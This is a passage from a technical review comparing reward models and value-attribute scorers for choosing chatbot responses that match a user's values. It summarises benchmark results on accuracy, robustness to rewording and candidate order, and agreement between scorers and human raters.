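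In a follow-up study, 982 participants ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, partly because combining many rankings averages out individual disagreements. One of the three responses to each prompt was a rewrite designed to meet more of the criteria, which may have made the test easier. On the original responses, the match with the combined ranking was only about 60%, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings. The two sets of responses differed in other ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

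The criteria can make a particular result easy to inspect. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The chat version of GPT-5 met two of the four core criteria, and the "thinking" version met all four. The chat version's answer didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and it lacked the required conversation starters and script. A developer who thinks a chatbot shouldn't urge parents to express unconditional love can delete that criterion. The thinking version would still lead, meeting all three remaining criteria while the chat version met two.

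But these criteria apply to only one prompt, so a user who wants more candour can't request it once for all later questions, as they could with a target profile of named values. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that optimising for the scores could encourage long, checklist-like answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

### Whether the names explain the choice

Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed ArmoRM partly so that people could see why a response scored well. In their example, 40% of a high score comes from helpfulness and 60% from length, and a developer who could see this split could remove the contribution from length. But this only works if the helpfulness score doesn't itself depend on length, and most of ArmoRM's attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity before the correction for verbosity.

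With named scores, a developer can see how much the honesty score added to the total, but not why the response scored high for honesty. Each head learns whatever predicts its ratings. If the raters mostly gave high honesty marks to long, careful-sounding answers, the honesty head could learn to reward length and tone and still predict the ratings well.

Prompted scores may have the same problem. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, someone asks what they can create with the programming language Java, and the reply is "Robots". GPT-3.5 gave this correct answer a below-average score for factual accuracy, −0.57. It gave an above-average score, 0.28, to a much longer reply that wrongly said Gian Lorenzo da Sica painted the *Mona Lisa* in the late 18th century. Two examples from an old model don't establish a pattern, but they are what we would expect if detail raised the accuracy score.

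The weights can also mislead a developer who reads them as a list of what people want, because they differ between the GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 versions of the compositional model. Readability counted in a response's favour in the GPT-3.5 version, with a weight of 0.18, but against it in the Flan-T5 version, with a weight of −0.12. Helpfulness had the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 version, 0.25, but a weight of only 0.04 in the Flan-T5 version. Most of the features were positively correlated, so shifting weight between them probably wouldn't change the predictions much.

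Two sets of criteria can also be similarly accurate but favour responses for different reasons. On RubricBench, the learned criteria and the human-written ones were almost equally accurate, but exactly one of the two was right on 26.8% of pairs. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, and the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the revised statement. Reading the criteria helped to find the fault, because they rewarded bullet points and coherence, and none covered whether the response had done the task.

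Measurements inside the network provide only indirect evidence. *reward-lens* (2026) located the layer at which the score gap between two responses reached half its final size. In a single-number model from Skywork, that layer was about 90% of the way through the network for every attribute tested. In ArmoRM it was earlier on average and varied much more between pairs of responses. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's several heads, but the two models were also trained differently, and the layer at which a score forms doesn't show what the score measures.

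A more direct test is to change one feature of a response and see which scores change. Adding a false statement should lower the honesty score, and adding harmless padding should not affect it. Wang, Mu and colleagues ran a related test on their experts by changing the weights instead of the text. Giving all the weight to the expert most closely associated with an attribute corrected more than 60% of the choices that the model had got wrong without that expert. This shows that the expert affects choices about that attribute, but it could still do so through length or tone. Editing the responses would help to check this. If response A scored higher for honesty after someone padded it with more good wishes, the head would be measuring length or warmth as well as honesty.

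## Tests of which selector picks the response that fits a person's values

A test of whether a selector follows a person's values needs a target set of values, candidate responses, and labels showing which candidate comes closest to the target. Adams and colleagues built such a test and ran standard reward models, Kaleido, and their own side-by-side scorer on it. No other study compares the two kinds of selector so directly, but the reward models were at a disadvantage because they weren't given the target.

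### One question and 117,649 targets

The moral half of the test comes from *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. Of its 35,411 questions, 2,325 have at least two different chatbot replies. In one, somebody asks whether it is better to break up with a partner amicably or burn all bridges. One reply recommends an amicable break-up and trying to stay friends, and the other says "I'm going to go with burn all bridges."

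The friendly reply agreed with the moral rules that all three of its workers had written, such as "It is good to end a relationship in a respectful manner." All three rules were about care, one was also about loyalty and another also about liberty. The bridge-burning reply disagreed with all three of its rules, which were all about care and loyalty, and one was also about fairness. The vote count described earlier turns these annotations into labels, which Adams and colleagues treat as the truth:

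| Reply | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay friends | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Burn bridges | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correct reply is the one whose labels are closest to the user's target levels under the distance rule. For a user who wants a level of 1 on every value, that is the friendly reply, at a distance of 0.99, compared with 1.79 for the bridge-burning reply. For a user who wants 0 on every value, it is the bridge-burning reply, at 0.93, compared with 1.62 for the friendly one.

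The researchers picked 336 moral scenarios so that each of the seven levels of each foundation appeared at least eight times, and set aside another 296 to supply worked examples. The other half of the test uses 500 scenarios from HelpSteer2, where people had rated two replies to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When a prompt asked for a limerick about trigonometry, a proper limerick got 5 for helpfulness and a four-line verse got 1. Because these are qualities of an answer, some of the resulting targets are strange, such as a target of 0 for correctness, which means the user is asking for the wrong answer.

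There are 117,649 possible moral targets and 3,125 possible targets for HelpSteer2, which has five qualities with five levels each. A selector that reads the target in its prompt has to run again for each target, which would take too long. The researchers therefore also drew random samples of 60 moral targets and 50 HelpSteer2 targets, with ten for each possible number of attributes. They looked separately at a high target with every level at 1 and a low target with every level at 0.

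The tests compared five selectors. The times below are for versions built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, except for Kaleido, which is a separate model.

| Selector | Knows the target? | How it picks a reply | Seconds per moral scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | No | Names the best reply | 8.5 |
| Standard reward model | No | Takes the highest reward | 0.1 |
| Kaleido | Yes | Applies the distance rule to its valence scores | 10.9 |
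| Prompted chooser | Yes | Reads the target in words and names a reply | 8.2 |
| Side-by-side scorer | Yes | Applies the distance rule to its scores | 131.0 |

### How the five selectors did

Averaged over the targets, the plain language models and the reward models chose the right reply out of two about half the time, as random choice would. Both did better on the high target than on the low one, and the gap was larger for the reward models, especially on HelpSteer2. Their training should produce this gap, since it rewards helpful, correct and decent answers.

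Kaleido and the prompted chooser did somewhat better than chance, and the side-by-side scorer did best. Kaleido's accuracy hardly changed as the target grew from one value to six, but it stayed only slightly above random. The prompted chooser got worse as targets became more complicated, and with all five HelpSteer2 qualities it was no better than random. These are the average accuracies on the sampled targets for the two strongest methods, each run five times per question:

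| Scenarios | Language model | Prompted chooser | Side-by-side scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The larger model raised the side-by-side scorer's accuracy by 9.4 points on HelpSteer2 but by only 0.8 on the moral scenarios, possibly because of the moral labels. A better model can judge more accurately whether a reply is caring, but it can't predict that one worker out of three will connect an amicable break-up with liberty.

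The prompted chooser also did poorly on the low target, because the language model still tended to pick decent replies when the prompt asked for the opposite. Kaleido and the side-by-side scorer were about equally accurate at both extremes. Adams and colleagues take this as evidence that the model should score the replies and a fixed rule should choose among them. This design makes the selector easier to steer, but a developer may not want one that picks the cruellest reply for a user who sets care to 0.

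To find out which parts of their method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the average accuracies over all possible targets, with a single run per question:

| Version | Moral, Llama 3B | Moral, Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each reply alone | 53.1% | 54.6% | 53.3% | 55.1% |
| Scores replies side by side | 53.2% | 55.8% | 54.4% | 55.3% |
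| Side by side, with five worked examples | 55.1% | 56.2% | 55.2% | 56.0% |

Showing the replies together added 0.1 to 1.2 points of accuracy, and the worked examples added 0.4 to 1.9. Worked examples did not help the prompted chooser, whose accuracy changed by −2.6 to +0.3 points. Taking the majority answer from five runs of the chooser helped much more in one case, raising its accuracy on moral scenarios with the small Llama model from 50.1% to 55.1%.

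The gains require much more computing time. A reward model could handle about 1,300 moral scenarios in the time the side-by-side scorer takes for one. Averaging five runs raises the scorer's time from 131 seconds to 221. The researchers attribute the slowness to the long prompts, the separate prompt for each value, and the software that forces the model to answer in a fixed format. A larger model was not always slower, since Mistral took 64 seconds and the smaller Llama model took 131. Better software could probably cut these times a lot. Reusing the scores for other users' targets would also save time, but a chatbot usually writes new candidates for every conversation, and few users would wait two minutes for it to choose one.

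### What a score near 50% means

The reward models' poor result is weak evidence about their quality, because a reward model ranks the two break-up replies the same way for every user and so must be wrong for a large share of the targets. Adams and colleagues say they included the reward models to show which way these models lean, not to compare performance directly.

The even spread of targets also makes reward models look worse than they would in practice. The test includes users who want no care, fairness or loyalty as often as users who want all three. Most real users probably want high levels of these values, and the reward models did better on those targets.

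A selector that ignores the target can score above 50% if it tends to pick neutral replies. In the break-up example, the friendly reply is correct for about 60% of the 117,649 targets, excluding ties, because its labels are closer to 0.5 than those of the bridge-burning reply. In any pair, the reply with the more neutral labels is the closest one for at least half the targets, because the targets are spread evenly around the middle of the scale. An average of 55% or 56% over all targets is therefore weak evidence of steering. Kaleido's and the side-by-side scorer's similar accuracy on the high and low targets is better evidence, because the correct reply is usually different at each extreme.

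The margins are also less certain than the paper suggests. It calls the differences between selectors statistically significant because the standard error across targets is below 0.1, but all the targets use the same 336 moral scenarios. For a single target, chance in the choice of scenarios gives a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Averaging over many targets reduces that error, but it can't make 336 scenarios as informative as 117,649. Some of the one-point differences in the table of versions could be due to chance, although every change is in the expected direction.

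The labels also cause odd results. Suppose a user's only target is 0.5 for liberty, which means neutral. The bridge-burning reply scores 0.5 because none of its three workers mentioned liberty, while the friendly reply scores 0.67 because one worker did. The test therefore counts the bridge-burning reply as correct for this user. If the user's only target concerns authority, both replies are equally close and the scenario doesn't count. Leaving out ties is reasonable, since neither choice would be wrong, but it means a one-value target covers only the scenarios where the workers' votes on that value differed between the replies, and a difference of one vote can be enough.

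Kaleido had two disadvantages. The researchers left out its relevance scores, and they gave it no worked examples, while the side-by-side scorer got five, labelled by the same workers who had labelled the test. Without those examples, the scorer averaged 53.2% over all moral targets with one language model and 55.8% with the other, so part of its lead came from learning how these labels work.

### Kaleido in medical triage

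Kaleido did much better in a test from the same company, Kitware. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used medical triage scenarios in which a decision-maker has to choose whom to treat or how to use scarce supplies. In one, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. A language model given no target treated the thief first. When prompted for high "moral desert", meaning that people who behave well deserve priority, it treated the other person first.

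The researchers tested one value at a time, with a high or a low target. Without a target, the language models scored exactly 50% in almost every case. That is the expected result for a selector that gives the same answer whichever target applies, since the answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The table gives the accuracy of two sizes of Kaleido and of four language models that had the target in their prompts:

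| Value | What a high level means | Kaleido-L | Kaleido-XXL | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing care | Staying with current patients | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Fairness | Treating people alike, whatever their group or past | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Moral desert | Favouring people who acted well | 87.5% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
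| Protocol focus | Following the rules without exceptions | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Risk aversion | Preferring predictable outcomes | 87.5% | 87.5% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Utilitarianism | Doing the most good overall | 71.4% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 69.0% | 64.3% | 73.8% |
| Average | | 80.7% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 65.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% |

Both versions of Kaleido scored higher on average than any of the prompted models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They had perfect scores on protocol focus but did no better than chance on fairness, where the largest Llama model got 83.3%. In this dataset, fairness means only that the decision-maker ignores friendship, group membership and past behaviour, whereas Kaleido learned a broader meaning from GPT-4's lists.

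The sample is very small, though. Every fairness score in the table is a multiple of one twelfth, which suggests that each may be based on as few as twelve judgements. One different answer would then move a score by more than eight points, so the rankings on individual values are unreliable.

Kaleido probably didn't do better in the triage test just because that test used one value at a time, since in the test by Adams and colleagues it was barely above random even with one value. Other differences are more likely to matter. The triage targets were always high or low, while the moral targets could be anywhere on a seven-level scale. The triage options are also actions, such as treating one patient before another, and Kaleido was trained on short descriptions of actions. These options were written to differ on the value in question, while the chatbot replies were not. Ravichandran and colleagues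 also used both Kaleido's relevance scores and its valence scores. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

They also tested describing users by demographics, though they didn't test a reward model. They told the same four language models a person's region, education level or income group, and asked them to answer opinion surveys as that person would. This raised average accuracy by 0.2 to 6.8 points, whereas naming the value in the triage test raised it by about 16 to 25 points. The tasks are different, but a statement of what somebody values seems much easier for a model to act on than a demographic label.

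### Telling a reward model the target

A standard reward model can take a user's values into account if someone writes them into the prompt. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, which is fairer to reward models than testing them without the values. The paper uses "reward model" broadly, since four of the six models it tested were general-purpose language models that read both responses and picked one. Only two were trained reward models, both from the developer Skywork.

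The user profiles came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and other topics. The researchers sorted about 94,000 respondents by how traditional or secular their values were, with religion and obedience counting as traditional, and by how much they emphasized economic and physical security over self-expression. They chose 18 respondents with varied combinations of views and turned each one's answers into about 200 plain statements, such as "God is not important in my life." They combined these 18 sets of statements with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 profiles. The style preferences covered whether the user likes answers that are long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

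GPT-4o generated the responses by answering 24 questions that real people had put to chatbots, such as "Should I believe in God?", once from each side of a survey item. It then rewrote the answers in the different styles. Combining 288 profiles, 24 questions, four kinds of style contrast and six ways to pair the responses gave 165,888 comparisons. The responses differed in values in two thirds of the comparisons and only in style in the rest. Three annotators checked 200 of the responses and found almost all acceptable.

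With the full profile, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time, compared with only 42% without any profile. The lower figure is below chance, so the model's own preferences apparently conflicted with the simulated users' more often than they matched. The next table gives approximate accuracies when the prompt included the full profile and an instruction to put values before style. Accuracy was a few points lower on pairs that contrasted a warm answer with a cold one.

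| Model | Type | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Prompted judge | 67% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompted judge | 62% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge | 60% | 54% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 3 8B | Trained reward model | 62% | – |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 56% | – |

The headline figure of 75% therefore comes from a language model that reasons about the user before choosing. The better of the two trained reward models reached about 62%, which is still above chance, so a single-number model can make some use of a description of the user. This reward model is about as accurate here as small prompted judges and needs no written reasoning.

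Accuracy was above 99% when the prompt contained only the facts that mattered for the question. The researchers had kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under exactly this condition, so the result shows that the responses differ in the intended way, but not that judging values is easy in general. The 25-point gap between the two conditions is more informative because it measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to find the one or two statements that matter among about 200.

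The profiles can also contain conflicting views, as real people's do. In one example, a user says that God is unimportant in their life but also thinks that children should learn religious faith. GPT-4.1-Mini picked the response in favour of faith when it answered straight away. When it reasoned first, its reasoning covered both statements, and it picked the correct response, which presented secular sources of meaning as equally good.

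### Leanings that get in the way

Ghate and colleagues also tested the six models without any information about the user. All six preferred responses that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority, and most differed only on subjects such as abortion, homosexuality and whether people can be trusted. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models favor values nobody chose for them. Once the user's profile was in the prompt, this preference had a small effect, with accuracy only about one or two points higher for secular users than for traditional ones.

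The models' preference for style over substance had a much larger effect. The researchers set up pairs in which one response matched the user's values but not their preferred style, and the other matched the style but not the values. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models chose the response with the right style more often, by an average of about 33 percentage points. The margin was largest, at 46.6 points, for the Skywork model built on Qwen. The result was similar when the researchers gave the models four statements of each kind. The original profiles contained about 200 statements on values and only four on style, which might have made the style preferences easier to spot.

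Suppose the user with the worried conscience believes strongly in being honest with friends and also likes a warm tone. A selector with this weakness could send the warm, evasive response A over the honest, blunt response B. A value-attribute scorer that rates only care, duty and fairness has no separate score for tone, so tone can affect its choice only by distorting those ratings. It may well distort the care rating, since a warm tone sounds caring.

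The researchers who built the benchmark acknowledge that the response they call misaligned is sometimes just more neutral than the other one, and that the survey leaves out many values, including those of Indigenous cultures. The survey respondents were real people, but they never saw the responses. The researchers used each person's survey answers to work out which response that person should prefer.

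### Finding the values that matter

A selector could avoid much of the 25-point loss by filtering the profile first. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* tests a simple filter for writing responses rather than choosing among them. A language model rates each of 19 values 0, 0.5 or 1 for relevance to the user's question. The system multiplies this rating by how much the user cares about the value compared with their own average, and passes only the two values with the highest results to the model that writes the answer. It also tells that model which relevant values the user considers unimportant. Across 152 profiles from a survey of Americans, answers written this way matched the user's values better than answers written with the whole profile or with demographic facts.

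Kaleido's relevance score could also filter values in a selector. For the business plan, it might keep care and duty and drop sanctity. But the filter needs to be accurate, because a value it wrongly drops can't influence the choice.

The same study looked at 10,000 opening requests that people sent to chatbots and found a conflict between values in 25% of those asking for personal advice.

### When personal preferences overlap

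Many personal preferences don't conflict with what most people want, and in those cases an ordinary reward model can do well without knowing anything about the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized RewardBench* with 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question came with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that deliberately avoided it. The selectors saw the question and both responses, but not the list or the user's history.

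The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. It had also written the responses, which may have helped. InternLM2, a single-number reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored 66% to 75%, and GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71%. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between what these users wanted and what people like in general. Human raters also gave the responses that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4, so a selector could improve its score by picking the more helpful response.

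Ma and colleagues found that putting a user's past questions and comments into the prompt made reward models less accurate, because the models hadn't been trained on such material. In *EVALUESTEER*, by contrast, adding a profile of the user helped. Plain statements of a user's beliefs are probably easier for a model to use than old messages, from which it first has to infer those beliefs.

These scores can't be compared directly with the near-random results on the moral targets. If one user wants an answer about a painting to cover its history and another wants it to cover technique, a thorough answer can please both, so an average of everybody's preferences is a good guide. That average is a poor guide to the moral targets, because no reply can be close to both a target of 1 for care and a target of 0.

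### A test with the same target for both

None of these studies tests a standard reward model and a value-attribute scorer with the same target and candidates. Adams and colleagues gave the target only to the scorers and the prompted chooser. Ghate and colleagues gave it to reward models but tested no value-attribute scorer, and Ravichandran and colleagues tested no reward model.

The missing test would not be hard to run on the existing moral scenarios. A researcher could describe each target in plain words at the start of the question, as the prompted chooser's instructions already do, and have the reward model score the replies to that question. Kaleido and the side-by-side scorer would apply the distance rule to the same target. Adding a selector that always picks the most neutral reply would show how much of each score comes from following the target.

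In all of these tests, the correct answer comes from a formula, an annotator or the instructions for writing the response, not from the person whose values are at stake. Asking that person would give better labels but take more work. For the business plan, researchers could first ask people how much they care about kindness and about honesty between friends, and later show them responses A, B and C and ask which one they would want to receive. Each selector would then have to predict the second set of answers from the first.

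## Whether the scores stay the same when they should

A selector that changes its choice when someone rewords the question or reorders the candidates may have been right the first time only by luck. The two types of scorer are not equally exposed to the changes that could upset a choice:

| What changes | Standard reward model | Value-attribute scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the scorer runs again | Safe, because no chance is involved | At risk if a prompted model writes its scores with some randomness; Kaleido's probabilities are safe |
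| The wording of the question or response | At risk | At risk, and the wording of the value's definition matters too |
| The order of the candidates | Safe if it scores each response alone | At risk if it sees the candidates together |
| A candidate joins or leaves | The other scores stay the same | At risk if it sees the candidates together, or if the rule rescales the scores |
| Another scorer does the job | At risk | At risk |
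| People do the job | At risk | At risk |

There is little direct evidence on whether scores change between repeated runs. In the test by Adams and colleagues, taking the majority answer from five runs raised the prompted chooser's accuracy with one language model, so its answers must often have differed between runs. Developers can remove this randomness by making the model always write its most probable next word, but this doesn't make the score more certain. A model that is almost evenly split between scoring a response 60 and 70 for care will then write the same number every time, until a trivial change to the prompt makes it write the other.

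### Rewording the question or the response

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. They paraphrased the text, added typos, put spaces around punctuation and appended empty phrases such as "and true is true". They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a single number and three that read both responses and pick one. Both types lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

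In RewardBench's maths questions, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The models had evidently learned by accident to favour boxed answers as well as correct maths.

The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the standard way:

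| Type of question | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The new model lost less accuracy on every type of question, but it also started lower, and on safety it was less accurate both before and after the changes. On paraphrases alone, its loss was smaller on safety (3.9 points compared with 11.8) and chat (1.4 compared with 5.0), but slightly larger on reasoning (5.5 compared with 4.9).

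A drop in accuracy can also understate how unstable a model is. If rewording turns ten right choices into wrong ones and ten wrong choices into right ones, accuracy stays the same although twenty choices have flipped. Newer tests look at the changes themselves. *DynaCF* (2026) keeps the question and the worse response fixed, rewrites the better response to neutralise its formatting, length or tone, and records whether the worse one now scores higher. *RMGAP* (2026) words each request in three equivalent ways. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's progress on a task. It counts a contradiction when a model scores the same attempt as a failure under one wording of the goal and as a success under another. It measures accuracy separately, which is necessary because a model that gave every attempt the same middling score would never contradict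 itself but couldn't distinguish success from failure.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a more adversarial test. It starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and searches for rewrites that reverse the ranking, using information from inside the model to decide which words to change. The models tested include Skywork's second generation, so the problem also affects newer models. The search shows that damaging rewrites exist, but it doesn't measure how often a user would encounter one. Because best-of-n searches for high scores, it could encounter them more often than a user would.

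*DynaCF* treats tone as a surface feature, which is reasonable when checking whether a sum is correct but not when scoring care. Removing the good wishes from response A makes it less caring, so its care score should fall. A fair test of a value-attribute scorer would need rewrites that preserve the warmth of a response as well as its advice.

### The order and number of candidates

Some models that compare responses are sensitive to order. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that read two responses and pick the better one. When shown the same pairs in both orders, one of these judges, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, picked whichever response came first more than 99% of the time. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a knockout in which the winner of each comparison meets the next candidate. If the current winner were always shown first, such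 a judge would almost always keep the first candidate through to the end. Because the procedure shuffles the candidates beforehand, the final choice would be almost random.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. This stops the judge from favouring either response, but Liu and colleagues show that it also makes the judge look less able to tell good responses from bad. Let D be the probability of picking the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of picking the second. For responses of similar quality, averaging multiplies the judge's measured sensitivity to quality by about

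1 − D²

A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, and its measured sensitivity falls to about 36% of the true value. Suppose it would prefer C to B 73% of the time without the order effect. With the effect, it picks C 96% of the time when C comes first and 23% when C comes second, so its average preference for C drops to 60%. A system that gives more weight to sensitive judges would therefore give this judge too little weight. On one benchmark, correcting for order moved GPT-4 ahead of an early Claude model, and the new ranking agreed with human votes.

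An average can hide order effects. In *STONIC*, order affected the choices of all 18 model configurations that gave enough valid answers to be tested. Ten leaned towards the option labelled A and eight leaned away from it, with the share of choices going to A ranging from 39% to 66%. The median lean was only about 2 points because the two directions nearly cancelled out.

These models were choosing between responses, whereas the side-by-side scorer from Adams and colleagues rates every candidate on one value at a time. Writing a separate reason and score for each candidate may weaken the effect of order. A developer could check this by shuffling A, B and C and seeing whether their care scores change.

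The number of candidates matters for a similar reason. If a fourth response joins A, B and C, a standard reward model still gives the first three the same scores, so the winner changes only if the fourth response wins. With a side-by-side scorer, adding the fourth might also change the order of the first three. Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find, but *STONIC* includes a related test. Models first rated ready-made responses one at a time, on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and later chose between pairs of them. In the ten configurations that passed all the study's reliability checks, the choice typically agreed with the earlier ratings about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. Ties on such a coarse scale pull the figure towards 50%, so it exaggerates the inconsistency. Even so, the two methods are clearly not interchangeable.

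### Rating against ranking

A scorer can compare texts without comparing the candidates with each other. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) first had several language models rate how far texts supported or opposed each of Schwartz's values, from −10 to 10. They then took 10,000 texts for each value, had models rank them in small groups, usually pairs, and combined the rankings into scores with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists.

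| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models' scores for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Rate at which models disagreed on support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
| Change in score after paraphrasing the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on support or opposition | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

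Ranking did better on every measure. Some of the fall in variance could just reflect smaller scores, since any method that shrinks scores towards zero brings them closer together. But shrinking can't change whether a score is positive or which of two texts scores higher, and ranking made both more consistent. The remaining inconsistency is large. Models disagreed about direction 29% of the time, and paraphrasing a prompt moved the average score by more than a tenth of the scale.

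To score a new response, the system ranks it alongside five stored texts with known scores, chosen to span the scale from strong opposition to strong support. It does this three times with different stored texts, then finds the score that best fits the response's position in the three rankings. The system never ranks new responses against each other, so adding or removing one can't affect another's score. A response's score could change between runs if the system draws different stored texts, but using a fixed set would prevent that.

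With three candidates and six values, the method would need 54 rankings, compared with six prompts for the side-by-side scorer. The human labels come from a dataset of short descriptions such as "Myles wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game", which are easier to judge than paragraphs of advice. But Kim and colleagues also ran their own study with 25 people, whose ratings differed on average by 1.4 points from the ranking-based scores and by 2.1 to 4.2 points from direct ratings by four language models.

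### Five scorers on the same answers

The scorer audit in *STONIC* shows how much results can depend on the choice of scorer. Chetvergov and colleagues collected free-text answers to 5,144 situations from 35 model configurations and scored them for Schwartz's ten values using five methods. Three methods use the same classifier, which detects whether a value is present. The other two use ValueLlama and FULCRA, a separately trained model that scores support and opposition. Two of the five methods first extract short value statements from the answer, as ValueLlama requires. The researchers compared the other methods with the version of the classifier that scores each sentence separately.

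| Scorer | What it measures | Answers with any nonzero score | Same top value as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama, on extracted statements | Support or opposition | 53.1% | 31.3% |
| Classifier, on extracted statements | Presence | 96.3% | 58.8% |
| Classifier, sentence by sentence | Presence | 97.1% | (reference) |
| Classifier, on the whole answer | Presence | 97.1% | 82.2% |
| FULCRA | Support or opposition | 97.1% | 32.1% |

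Even the same classifier gave a different top value for 18% of answers when it was applied to whole answers instead of sentence by sentence. FULCRA's match was low partly because it found several values in almost every answer and its two highest scores typically differed by only 0.00024, so its top value was often close to arbitrary.

A low match with the reference doesn't prove that a scorer is wrong, since a value can be present in an answer that opposes it. But the researchers looked at eight answers that ValueLlama had left blank and the classifier had scored strongly, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value. When an answer mentioned illegality and fear of arrest, the classifier could label it as conformity from the original text but as security from the extracted statements.

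To compare the scorers with people, three annotators marked each of the ten values in 200 answers as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. Their judgements agreed 74% of the time on whether a value was present. Chance would produce about 55% agreement, because most values are absent from most answers. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.415 for presence and 0.403 for the four-way labels, both moderate.

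The researchers treated a value as present if at least two annotators saw it, and tested three of the scorers against these majority labels. One measure is the probability that a scorer gives a higher score to a present value than to an absent one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. FULCRA reached 0.893, the classifier on extracted statements 0.784 and ValueLlama 0.585. FULCRA's scores were available for only 91 answers, so the comparison isn't quite even. The test also suits ValueLlama poorly, because its developers trained it to judge support and opposition. The sentence-by-sentence classifier, which is the reference, wasn't part of this comparison, so it's unclear how well it matches people on these answers.

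Averages hide most of this disagreement. When the researchers ranked 17 configurations by an overall consistency score, replacing ValueLlama with any of the other scorers barely changed the order, with rank correlations between 0.966 and 0.988. This is partly because every version of the overall score includes the same measure of the models' choices. On 10,600 individual ready-made responses, however, the correlations between three of the scorers were only 0.11 to 0.14. Researchers can often rely on averages to learn which values a model tends to express, but a selector has to score individual responses. Replacing ValueLlama with FULCRA could therefore easily change which of A, B and C it sends.

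### How closely scorers match people

Other studies report anything from near-perfect parity with people to very weak agreement. These are the correlations for language models used as scorers without special training:

| Study | What people rated | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to dilemmas between two opposed values | 0.760 | 0.748 |
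| *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* | Advice, on six values per response | Not reported | 0.48 |
| *Whose Values?* | Social media posts, on 19 values per post | 0.201 | 0.165 |

Much of the spread comes from the task. Zhang and colleagues built dilemmas that force a choice, such as whether an athlete about to break a record should stop to help a collapsed rival. An answer usually picks one side, so its values are easy to see. The human raters were three students on the same degree course, who may also have shared assumptions about what the values mean. On the separate question of whether a response defended or criticised a value, the correlations were slightly further apart, at 0.763 between people and 0.735 between GPT-4o and people.

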